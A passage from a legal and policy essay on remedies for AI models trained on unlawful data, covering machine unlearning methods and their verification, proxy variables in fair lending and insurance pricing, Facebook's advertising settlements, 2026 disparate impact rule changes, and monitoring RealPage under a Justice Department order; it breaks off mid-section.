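A regulator that steps in after training has options besides leaving the model alone or destroying it. The company can retrain the model from scratch without the unlawful data or, if it planned ahead, may be able to retrain only part of the system. It can also adjust the finished weights to weaken the data's effect, or leave the weights unchanged and block certain answers. Each option usually costs less than the one before and gives less assurance that the data no longer affects the model. Researchers often call all four *machine unlearning*, although blocking answers removes nothing from the model.

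### What complete removal means

Training a large model involves chance, because the computer starts from random weights and reads the data in random order. Two runs on identical data produce different models, so nobody can say exactly which model the company would have had without the unlawful data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities. Removal is exact if every possible model is as likely to result from training on the data and then removing it as from never using the data:

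P(model after removal) = P(model trained without the data)

Exact removal doesn't always change the model. Suppose only one of the three leases behind the invented company's rent formula was unlawful. All three lie on the same straight line, so retraining on the other two gives the same weights, 2,200 and −50. The old model therefore already meets the standard, and tenants pay what they paid before.

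Approximate removal allows a small gap, which the usual definition describes with two numbers, ε and δ. For any group of possible models,

P(after removal) ≤ e^ε × P(trained without the data) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, removal can make a result at most about 10.5 percent likelier than it should be, plus one chance in a million. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that researchers developed nearly all the methods with such guarantees for simpler systems, such as image classifiers. Most methods for language models come with no guarantee, so a court has to rely on tests.

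### Retraining from scratch

Retraining without the data meets the exact standard by definition, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad cite a language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, whose original training took 184,000 hours of processor time. Retraining it to remove even a few records would take about that much again.

In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, describes how companies avoid retraining their models when someone asks them to erase personal data. They delete the source data and leave it out of future training, but keep the models already trained on it. Kota defends the practice but acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested it.

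Retraining also works only as well as the search for the data to be removed. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained new models from scratch, but the new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages. Some were simple patterns, such as counting, but others had survived in the data as near-copies or shorter fragments. Filters that also caught partial matches cut the figure to about 1 percent.

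Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reproduce chosen passages by training it on overlapping fragments, each too short to count as a copy. A company acting in bad faith could do the same without violating an order that forbids only exact copies.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to meet the exact standard with less computation. The company divides its data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a small model on each. The system combines the models' votes to produce each answer. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. It can save more time by training on each shard in slices and storing a copy of the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy that predates the record.

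With 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining one shard, or 5 percent of the system. Scattered records quickly use up this advantage. Each record has a 95 percent chance of missing any particular shard, so the average number of shards that *n* records touch is 20 × (1 − 0.95^n):

| Records to remove | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
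| 100 | 19.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, which would be 60 requests here. Sharding is therefore useful for occasional requests from individuals but not for most legal orders, which concern thousands or millions of records.

The exception is a company that sorted its data by source. In the earlier example, a developer trained a general model on 4 billion images, including 2 million unlawful photos from one app. If the developer had spread those photos evenly over 20 shards, each shard would contain about 100,000 and the developer would have to retrain all 20. If it had kept each source's images together, it would have to retrain only one. Regulators could encourage companies to organise data this way before a problem arises.

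Sharding can also make a model worse, because each small model learns from less data. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, it made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photos of house numbers, and reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of images that is much harder to classify, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that drop to about 2 points, but the earlier model would also have to be free of the unlawful data.

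*DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes the method as impractical for language models because storing, retraining and running so many models requires too much computing power and memory. The method also cannot be applied to an existing model, because the training data must be divided into shards before training.

### Adjusting the finished weights

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished model. A common one, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by changing the model's weights to make each next word of the unwanted text less likely instead of more likely. Developers often combine it with ordinary training on text they want to keep, because otherwise the model can get worse at everything.

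This takes very little computation. Hutson and colleagues report that two researchers used a related method to get a 7-billion-weight model to stop reproducing the Harry Potter books, which took about one hour of processor time.

But the result depends on how the company originally trained the model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders, then tried to remove one dataset from each model. The effect of removal on the models' accuracy in a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Removal was usually slowest when the unwanted data had come last.

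A removal procedure that turns two models trained on the same data into two different models can't make both match the model that retraining without the unwanted data would have produced. Yu and colleagues proved this only for a simplified linear model and for methods that use just the unwanted data. Still, a company that shows a regulator how well its method worked on one model has given little evidence that it will work on another.

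### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

Researchers can test whether unlearning has removed anything by training the model a little further and seeing how quickly the lost ability returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, did this with Yi-6B, an open-weight model that scored 78.9 percent on the data they wanted to remove. Six unlearning methods lowered the score, but after one more pass over the same data, it was back to about 77 percent for two of them. When the researchers made many removals in a row with stronger settings, the loss was sometimes permanent, but the model usually lost other abilities too. They found one case in which the removal seemed both targeted and irreversible.

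Retraining a model on the removed data is a flawed test of whether unlearning worked, because even a model that had never seen the data would learn something from it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so a model that had answered 70 percent of the test questions correctly before unlearning would answer about 62 percent correctly after retraining. This recovery means that most of the information must still have been in the weights.

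In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared a model that had unlearned data with one that had never seen it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster. A model can therefore keep what it learned from forbidden data even if it passes every test of its answers.

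*A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that supposedly removed text still produced a distinctive pattern in the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer, while text the model had never seen did not. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that removed material returns quickly because unlearning leaves many weaker patterns in these numbers alone and mostly changes a few dominant ones, which further training easily restores.

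A newer method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed the return of removed knowledge in a Llama 2 model more than standard methods did, but less than retraining. Another, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), trains the model specifically to erase traces of that knowledge from the intermediate numbers it computes. It withstood several attacks, including further training, better than earlier methods did.

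Lee and colleagues came closest to matching retraining. They applied an ordinary unlearning method, partly scrambled a copy of the unlearned model's weights, and trained that copy to imitate the unlearned model. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained without the data, and the method used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as retraining. However, the tests used small models and simple tasks, and saving 20 to 40 percent of the computation may not justify giving up the certainty of full retraining.

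People can also infer a removed fact from related facts that remain in the model. If a model no longer outputs the name of someone's father, but still outputs the names of the person's brother and the brother's father, anyone can work out the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on four models with 55 such facts. No method removed at least 80 percent of what was needed to block the inference while keeping 80 percent accuracy on other facts.

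### Blocking outputs

A filter between the model and its users can block a person's phone number or a copyrighted passage without changing the model's weights. It can work the day the company installs it, and the company can correct it when it fails. It also protects people whose details the model infers from other data, whereas retraining may not.

But a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the company may need to keep a list of the phone numbers it was supposed to delete. Filters also don't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

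Sometimes the law requires only suppression. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from search results for people's names in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. But Hutson and colleagues argue that a filter alone can't satisfy a legal duty to delete, and they want this written into orders.

### The dispute over unlearning as a remedy

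Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning can't deliver what many policymakers expect from it. Suppressing an answer leaves the data's influence in the model, and a model may still produce the answer after the data is removed. In their example, an image generator trained only on permissively licensed images could still draw Mickey Mouse, because some of those images were personal photos that showed him. A model can also explain a dangerous recipe that a user pastes into the prompt, even if the company has removed such recipes from its training data. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and advise judges to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results.

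Hutson and colleagues accept most of these limits but think unlearning is still useful as a partial remedy, because destroying a model may be disproportionate, and a regulator with no other option may do nothing. They would use retraining or sharding where the law requires deletion, and filters and methods that need less computing power for everyday protection.

The objection about outputs also matters less in some cases. If a company's offence was to use photos without consent, removing the photos fully addresses that offence, even if the model can still draw similar faces. Bogen and colleagues themselves say that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant in such a case. If the harm is that a chatbot reveals home addresses, a good filter may protect people better than retraining.

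Their pessimism about the technology looks a little too strong given Lee and colleagues' results. Still, Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes existing methods as unsuitable for routine use in large commercial systems. For now, a court should require a company that relies on approximate unlearning to prove that it worked.

### What an order should specify

The order should first set the *standard of removal*. If the company had no right to use the data, the order should cover exact copies, near-copies and fragments, and the default should be retraining the model, or only the affected shards if the company already trained it in shards. The order could allow approximate unlearning if the model passes a demanding test. If the harm comes from what the model reveals, the order could instead set a maximum rate at which testers can extract the information. An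 order that relies on a filter also has to let the company keep whatever the filter needs, under strict limits on access.

The *test* should include further training, because questions alone can't distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. Suppose the unlawful data contains 1,000 private facts that nobody could guess from one another. An inspector trains a copy of the model on 500 of them and asks about the other 500. For comparison, the inspector also asks about 500 similar facts that were never in the company's data. The results might look like this:

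| Questions about | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld facts, if unlearning removed them | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| Withheld facts, if unlearning hid them | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Similar facts the company never had | 5% | 5% | 8% |

The company shouldn't learn in advance which facts the inspector will withhold, or it could concentrate on those. It should also have to repeat the test after major updates, because Xu and colleagues cite evidence that even training on unrelated data can bring removed knowledge back.

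The *deadline* has to leave enough time for the removal method. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension, and retraining a large model may take longer. The order could require the company to stop using the data immediately, switch off the affected feature within days, and pass the test within a few months.

An order to remove the data's influence also has to specify what happens if the company fails to do so. Hutson and colleagues suggest that the company should then have to delete the model, or the affected part of it. The Ring order did the opposite by making an exception where deletion was infeasible. A company that would lose its model if removal proved infeasible has a good reason to keep records and organise its data so that removal is possible.

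Finally, the order must cover *copies and derived models*. The company should list every backup, fine-tuned version and model trained on the original's outputs, and name the customers who received them. It can delete or replace the copies it controls. Fine-tuned versions start from the original weights, so they should have to pass the same test.

Developers often train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. If the teacher learned from unlawful data, the student may have picked up some of the same knowledge. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) proposes training the student in stages, each with a different group of teachers. If the unlawful data affected only the teachers in the third of four stages, the developer would have to correct those teachers and repeat the last two stages.

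An order that bans every model derived from the original would also ban the method Lee and colleagues found most effective, because that method trains the new model on the old one's outputs. The wording of the Cambridge Analytica order is probably broad enough to ban it. A better clause would let the company train a successor on the outputs of an unlearned model, provided the successor passes the test and the company then destroys the original.

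## Barring protected characteristics and the variables that stand in for them

Discrimination law restricts how companies use data that they may lawfully hold. American mortgage lenders, for instance, must report their applicants' race and sex but may not let either affect a loan. Removing such a variable from the software is easy but often achieves little, because other variables carry much of the same information.

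### Why the law forbids accurate information

Two American statutes matter most for lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers renting, buying and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every aspect of a credit transaction (*The Fair Lending Model*, 2026). Lawyers distinguish two kinds of claim under these laws. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more than another without a good enough business reason. A ban on using race as an input targets disparate treatment.

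The ban applies even if the characteristic helps to predict who will repay. The law professor Gillis points out in *The Input Fallacy* that the credit statute prohibits discrimination based on age, marital status and income from public assistance, all of which could plausibly affect the risk of default. Race and sex may also predict a borrower's future income if employers discriminate. A lender that used them would disadvantage the victims of that discrimination a second time.

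The Supreme Court took a similar view of pensions in 1978. A Los Angeles utility had made its female employees contribute about 15 percent more than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but held that the law protects individuals, and many women don't outlive the average man.

### How a model rebuilds a missing variable

Suppose two groups of borrowers, A and B, are the same size. In group A 10 percent default, and in group B 20 percent do. 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B live in area 1, and everyone else lives in area 2. Where people live does not itself affect whether they repay.

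A model that sees the group predicts 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B, a gap of 10 points. Suppose the law removes the group and leaves the model only the area. Four-fifths of the people in area 1 belong to A, so the default rate there is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The same calculation gives 18 percent for area 2. The average predictions for the two groups are then

A: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 18% = 13.2%
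B: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 18% = 16.8%

So 3.6 of the 10 points remain, although the model is never given anyone's group. The ban also changes who bears the burden within each group. A member of A who lives in area 2 now gets a prediction of 18 percent, and a member of B in area 1 gets 12 percent.

A second proxy brings back more of the gap. Suppose 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B also own a certain brand of phone, and that within each group the phone has nothing to do with the area. Someone who lives in area 1 and owns the phone has a 94 percent chance of belonging to A, so the model predicts 10.6 percent. For someone with neither trait it predicts 19.4 percent, and for someone with only one it predicts 15 percent. The gap between the groups' averages grows to 5.3 points. Further proxies of the same kind would have these effects:

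| Proxies the model sees | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| 1 | 12% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 19.8% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 9.5 |

Real proxies overlap, so each one adds less than the table suggests, but a lender may have hundreds of them.

Barring the area and the phone as well would give everyone a prediction of 15 percent and close the gap. Borrowers in A would then pay more than their own risk justifies and borrowers in B less. The law may intend this result, but real variables are harder to give up. A zip code (an American postcode) is the standard example of a proxy for race, yet Gillis notes that it also carries information about local swings in house prices, which affect default.

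The example also assumes that group membership itself predicts default. If the whole difference in default rates came from income, and income were among the model's inputs, removing group membership would not change its predictions.

### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis tested input rules on a hypothetical lender using partly real data. She used mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. The data didn't show who later defaulted, so she simulated defaults from lenders' past approvals and denials and adjusted them to match published default rates. She then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and applied it to 2,000 others.

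She first checked whether the remaining variables revealed a characteristic that the lender had removed. A model using them predicted whether a borrower was older than the local median with a score of 0.84, and marital status with a score of 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.84 means that, given a random borrower from each age group, the model picks the older one 84 percent of the time. These were mostly traditional lending variables, and shopping habits or phone data would probably reveal more.

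Next she removed race from the default model. The typical minority applicant still had a higher predicted risk than the typical white applicant. When she also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race, the difference narrowed but didn't disappear. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables makes more similar predictions for everyone.

The simulation shows how little an exclusion can achieve, but not how large the remaining gap would be at a real lender. Because the defaults came from past approval decisions, any bias in those decisions would also appear as risk. Gillis also writes that ordinary lending variables identify Black borrowers better than zip codes do, but this claim is best left aside because the scores printed beside it, 0.79 for the lending variables and 0.86 for zip codes, indicate the opposite.

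Some scholars would replace the list of forbidden variables with a list of approved ones. Gillis objects that this could shut out people whom traditional lenders already overlook. About 11 percent of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3 percent had a record with too little information to score. A record of paying rent on time could help them only if lenders are allowed to use it. She cites a finding from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that one lender's model using such data approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at average rates 16 percent lower.

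### When hiding the group widens the gap

Removing a protected characteristic can even create a gap in predicted risk between groups whose true risk is the same. A numerical version of Gillis's college example shows how. Half the people in each of two groups, A and B, are able. Able people default 10 percent of the time and everyone else 20 percent, so each group's true default rate is 15 percent. The lender can't observe ability, only whether someone graduated from college. All graduates are able, but because colleges discriminate against B, 40 of every 100 people in A are graduates, compared with 20 of every 100 in B.

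A model without data on group membership predicts a default rate of 10 percent for graduates and 17.1 percent for everyone else. Its predictions average 14.3 percent for A and 15.7 percent for B, although the groups are equally risky. Non-graduates in B default less often than those in A because more of them are able people whom colleges turned away. A model with that data predicts 16.3 percent for non-graduates in B and 18.3 percent for those in A, so its predictions average 15 percent for both groups.

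But this model gives two non-graduates different predictions because of their group, which may well be illegal. Some scholars have proposed avoiding this by *orthogonalizing* inputs. The lender includes race as an input during training, so that the model attributes the effect of race to race itself rather than to its proxies. When the lender scores real applicants, it enters the same value for race for everyone.

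In the example with two areas, this removes the gap entirely. A model trained on both group and area assigns the whole difference to group and none to area. If the lender then enters the same average group value for everyone, every applicant gets 15 percent.

The method is less reliable in real models. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tried it on American mortgage data and German credit data, using a lasso, a technique that keeps only the variables that add most to a prediction. The weights on race and sex varied enough between models to make a meaningful difference to the groups' outcomes. According to *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), even a little noise in the data changed which variables the lasso kept. If the lasso drops race but keeps its proxies, giving everyone the same value for race has no effect.

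### Testing each variable

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, still think the law can work through inputs, provided each variable passes a statistical test. Their *input accountability test* splits a variable into two parts:

variable = part explained by the legitimate target + remainder

Under one test, a lender can't use a variable if the part of it that creditworthiness doesn't explain correlates with a protected characteristic. The same test would apply to an employer that needs strong workers and screens applicants by height. Among people of equal strength, men are still taller on average than women, so height fails the test and the employer should measure strength instead.

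The area in the lending example also fails. Of every 100 people in each group, 90 in A and 80 in B repay their loans. Of those who repay, 72 in A (80%) live in area 1, but only 16 in B (20%) do. Area therefore still indicates a person's group, even among people who repay.

Gillis replies that hardly any variable could pass. Incomes differ between groups even among people who repay, so income would probably fail, and a lender might have to charge everyone the same rate. The test also examines variables one at a time, but a flexible model can combine several harmless-looking ones into a good guess at someone's race.

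The loss of accuracy may be smaller than she fears. In slides on a credit application, Bartlett and colleagues report that a measure of the model's fit fell from 0.108 to 0.1054, or about 2.4 percent, and describe the results as workable for firms. One application can't settle the matter, and much depends on how large a correlation the test allows, because with enough data almost any variable will show some correlation with race.

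### Why keep input rules at all

Gillis would have regulators test outcomes instead. A lender would submit its pricing software before using it, and the regulator would run it on hypothetical borrowers to see what each group would pay. As with any rule on outputs, someone has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It is also hard to tell whether a difference in price reflects a real difference in risk, because lenders see repayment only from people who got a loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops ways to compare models despite these missing outcomes. Some of these methods depend on assumptions about how lenders chose their borrowers.

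Input rules have advantages even when they don't close the gap. A developer who reads "do not use sex" knows how to comply before writing any code, whereas compliance with a limit on outcomes may depend on who applies next year. Input rules are also easier to enforce against software than against people. A loan officer who meets an applicant can't prove that race played no part in the decision, but a company can remove race from its software's inputs. As Gillis acknowledges, a regulator can check this if the company documents those inputs. If it doesn't, the check requires technical testing.

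Dignity is another reason to ban the use of protected characteristics. A bank that charges a woman more and tells her it did so because she is a woman has insulted her, even if its statistics are sound and the average woman would pay the same with or without the ban. A limit on average prices wouldn't prevent that insult.

An order can combine the two approaches if it distinguishes collecting data from using it. Measuring a racial gap requires knowing or estimating people's race, but federal rules generally stop American lenders from asking about race outside mortgages. A better order would bar the lender from using race in its decisions but let the lender or an independent auditor hold data on race separately for testing.

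### Facebook's two advertising tools

Facebook ran restricted and unrestricted versions of a tool side by side, which provided an unusually good test of an input rule. In March 2019 it settled lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others over advertisements for housing, jobs and credit for just under $5 million. Advertisers in those fields could no longer select their audience by age, sex or zip code, and had to target an area with a radius of at least 15 miles.

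The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of customers and looks for other Facebook users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit advertisers only, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which didn't use age, sex, zip code or certain other details to find similar people.

The computer scientist Piotr Sapiezynski and his co-authors uploaded the same lists to both tools, choosing lists whose make-up they knew, such as one with only women. They then paid to advertise to the resulting audiences and compared who saw the advertisements. The restricted tool's audiences were skewed by sex and age almost as much as the original's, and the researchers also found a skew by race. When they used a list of Facebook employees to advertise a job through the restricted tool, nearly nine in ten of the people who saw the advertisement were men, compared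 with a little over half for a control list.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the company had removed the inputs from a real product. But the researchers couldn't inspect the software, and some of the skew may have arisen later, when Facebook chose which members of an audience would see an advertisement. That choice has a large effect of its own. In a separate 2019 experiment, Muhammad Ali, Sapiezynski and others gave Facebook identical targeting instructions for several job advertisements. The advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent female.

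In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under that law, and agreed to withdraw its Special Ad Audiences tool. The settlement also regulated who actually saw housing advertisements. Meta had to build a system that compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with the people who have seen it, and adjusts its bids for advertising space to bring the makeup of the two groups closer. Because most users don't tell Meta their race, the system estimates it for groups of users from surnames and location.

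The parties agreed on targets for the end of 2023. The difference between the eligible audience and the audience that saw the advertisement had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race. For example, if women are half of the eligible users and account for 58 percent of the views, the difference is 8 points, which is within the limit. An independent reviewer checked the results.

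A 2025 evaluation by Basileal Imana and colleagues showed that the new measure has its own weaknesses. The settlement counts views, so Meta can improve its figures by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women, or by showing it to fewer men. In their experiments the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. A drafter could fix part of this by requiring Meta to count individuals and setting a minimum reach for each group.

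The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless a court extended it, Meta can now decide whether to keep the system.

### A student lender's variables

A regulator can object to particular proxies without banning every variable that correlates with race, as Massachusetts did with the student lender Earnest. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million after the attorney general objected to two inputs. One was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The other was immigration status, which Earnest used to automatically reject some applicants who lacked a green card.

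The college default rate works much like the area in the lending example. It assigns every graduate of a college the average record of its former students, and colleges differ in their racial make-up. It probably also predicts repayment somewhat, so a lender could defend it as relevant. Earnest would have had a stronger defence if it had tested whether the variable improved its predictions enough to justify any racial disparity, but the attorney general alleged that it hadn't tested its models for such disparities.

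The settlement requires Earnest to test its models in future, keep written policies on its use of AI, and report to the state. The testing matters more than the objection to any one variable. If Earnest replaced the college default rate with the college's name, tuition fees or location, a model could recover much of the same information, and only a test of the results would reveal it.

### Sex and insurance prices in Europe

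The European Union applied an input rule to a whole industry. A 2004 directive banned insurers from using sex to set premiums, but it let countries make an exception where reliable statistics showed that sex affected risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer otherwise identical men and women the same price on new contracts.

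Average prices for men and women still differ. In Britain, the comparison website Confused.com reported that men paid about £27 a year more than women for car insurance around the time the rule took effect, and about £101 more by early 2017. This doesn't prove that insurers got around the rule, because men may drive further or own more powerful cars, and insurers may charge for both.

The economist Stephen McDonald tested whether occupation was serving as a proxy for sex by comparing quotes for people in different jobs. After the ruling, young drivers in mostly male jobs faced higher premiums relative to those in mostly female jobs. Sex predicts accidents best among young drivers, so insurers would gain most from a proxy for it in that group. Insurers may not have intended this, since a model that loses one useful variable will put more weight on others that predict the same claims.

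Customers can also reveal information by what they buy. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild modelled a ban on sex-based prices for British retirement annuities, which pay an income for life. Women live longer, so equal prices should shift money from men to women. But if insurers offer several contracts, people who expect to die sooner, more of whom are men, can choose one that pays more in the early years. The economists calculated that this sorting could halve the amount the ban would otherwise shift to women.

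Even so, the ruling achieved its narrower aim. An insurer can't quote a man and a woman different prices when all their other answers on the form are the same, and anyone can check this by filling in the form twice and changing only the sex.

### Disparate impact in late 2026

American federal agencies have been moving away from rules on discriminatory effects. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow claims of disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

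An agency can't change the statute itself, and Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

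Housing law has changed less. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its disparate impact rule. The Federal Register (2026) notice describes the 2013 version of that rule. The withdrawal was still only a proposal in late April, when Lehman (2026) wrote *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies whatever the department does. Mortgages fall under both statutes, so a mortgage lender can still face a disparate impact claim when a credit card company might not.

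Federal agencies have also dropped disparate impact outside lending. The Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Education Department dropped it for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

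States are moving the other way. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-based decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

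That argument is strongest against a model that takes an applicant's race as an input, like the one that corrected for unfair college admissions. It is weaker against a lender that builds several models without race, finds that they predict default about equally well, and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for finding such models and tests it on consumer finance data. The lender uses race to compare the models, but no applicant's race affects their own score. If the courts accept that distinction, a state can require lenders to reduce the gap without making them break the federal ban on using race.

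## Supervising a company under an order

Most input restrictions are harder to check than Europe's ban on pricing insurance by sex, because only the company can see what data its software reads. RealPage, for example, still collects its clients' confidential records, so someone has to monitor it for years.

### The plan and the monitor

Supervision starts with administrative requirements. The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed judgment gave RealPage 30 days from the preliminary order to appoint an antitrust compliance officer and write a compliance policy, both subject to the department's approval. Each year, RealPage must also train everyone who develops, sells or advises on its pricing software. A missing policy or a skipped training session is easy to spot, but a good policy doesn't show whether the software complies with the order.

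The department also chooses an outside monitor, whom the court must approve. RealPage may suggest three candidates, but the department doesn't have to choose any of them. RealPage pays the monitor and any experts the monitor hires. It can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance, so it can't delay an inspection by arguing that the monitor has gone too far.

The monitor proposes a work plan within 30 days of being appointed. RealPage has 14 days to comment, and the department settles any dispute. The monitor then serves a three-year term, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

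The judgment sets no deadline for the department to request a monitor and doesn't require the monitor to have any particular knowledge. The American Antitrust Institute urged the department to act immediately and to pick someone with the necessary expertise. A former prosecutor might interview staff well and still miss a line of code that reads the wrong database table, so the quality of supervision depends heavily on the experts the monitor hires.

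### Inventory, access and logs

To tell whether forbidden data reached a model, an inspector first has to know where the data is. The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed judgment against the landlord Willow Bridge gives the company 180 days to report the existence and location of any structured dataset that contains outsiders' confidential data. The duty doesn't cover loose emails or notes. If an inspector later finds a dataset that should have been reported but wasn't, the omission is itself a breach. RealPage's judgment doesn't explicitly require an inventory.

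The next safeguard is to limit which people and programs can open the data. RealPage's pricing program, for example, shouldn't have permission to read other owners' current leases. Permission settings show who could have opened a file, and logs show who did. Neither will reveal a breach if an authorised program reads the leases, calculates an average and passes it on under another name.

Logs can also record what data each training run used. Suppose the invented rent company has 80,000 leases old enough for training, and the log shows that a run read 92,000. The company then has to explain the other 12,000. A log showing exactly 80,000 wouldn't prove that the company complied, because the company wrote the log and could have left out a second run.

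The monitor can compare the log with records that someone else keeps. If the log shows 40 hours of rented computing and the cloud provider billed the company for 55, 15 hours are unaccounted for. This works better for large models than for small ones, which may train in minutes on a computer the company owns.

The judgment does not expressly require RealPage to log its training runs. But the company must provide documents "sufficient to show" how its software is trained, which gives it a reason to keep some records. A drafter should specify which records to keep and for how long.

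### Retraining and code inspection

RealPage's own engineers retrain the models, leaving new model files and the code and data that produced them. If an old, non-compliant model is still setting rents after the deadline, the breach is obvious. A new file proves that the company trained a model but not which data it used, because different data can produce the same weights, as the example with three leases showed.

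The monitor and the U.S. Department of Justice can both obtain the software's code and its pseudocode, a plain-language description of the steps the software takes. The department says this allows "independent verification". An inspector who finds that the pricing code requests rivals' current leases has found a breach. Comparing the code with the description can also reveal steps the description omits.

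Suppose the company's pricing code reads a column called "area demand". The name doesn't show whether another program calculated that column from public listings or from rivals' rental applications, so an inspector has to trace it back to its source. The code the inspector reads may also differ from the version setting rents that day.

The department's explanation of the judgment says RealPage must also provide documents about changes to how the software is trained and sets prices. The judgment's inspection clause doesn't mention these changes, although Willow Bridge's does. The monitor's broad access to records probably covers this gap while there is a monitor.

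### Certificates and internal audits

Each year, several people at RealPage must make statements under penalty of perjury:

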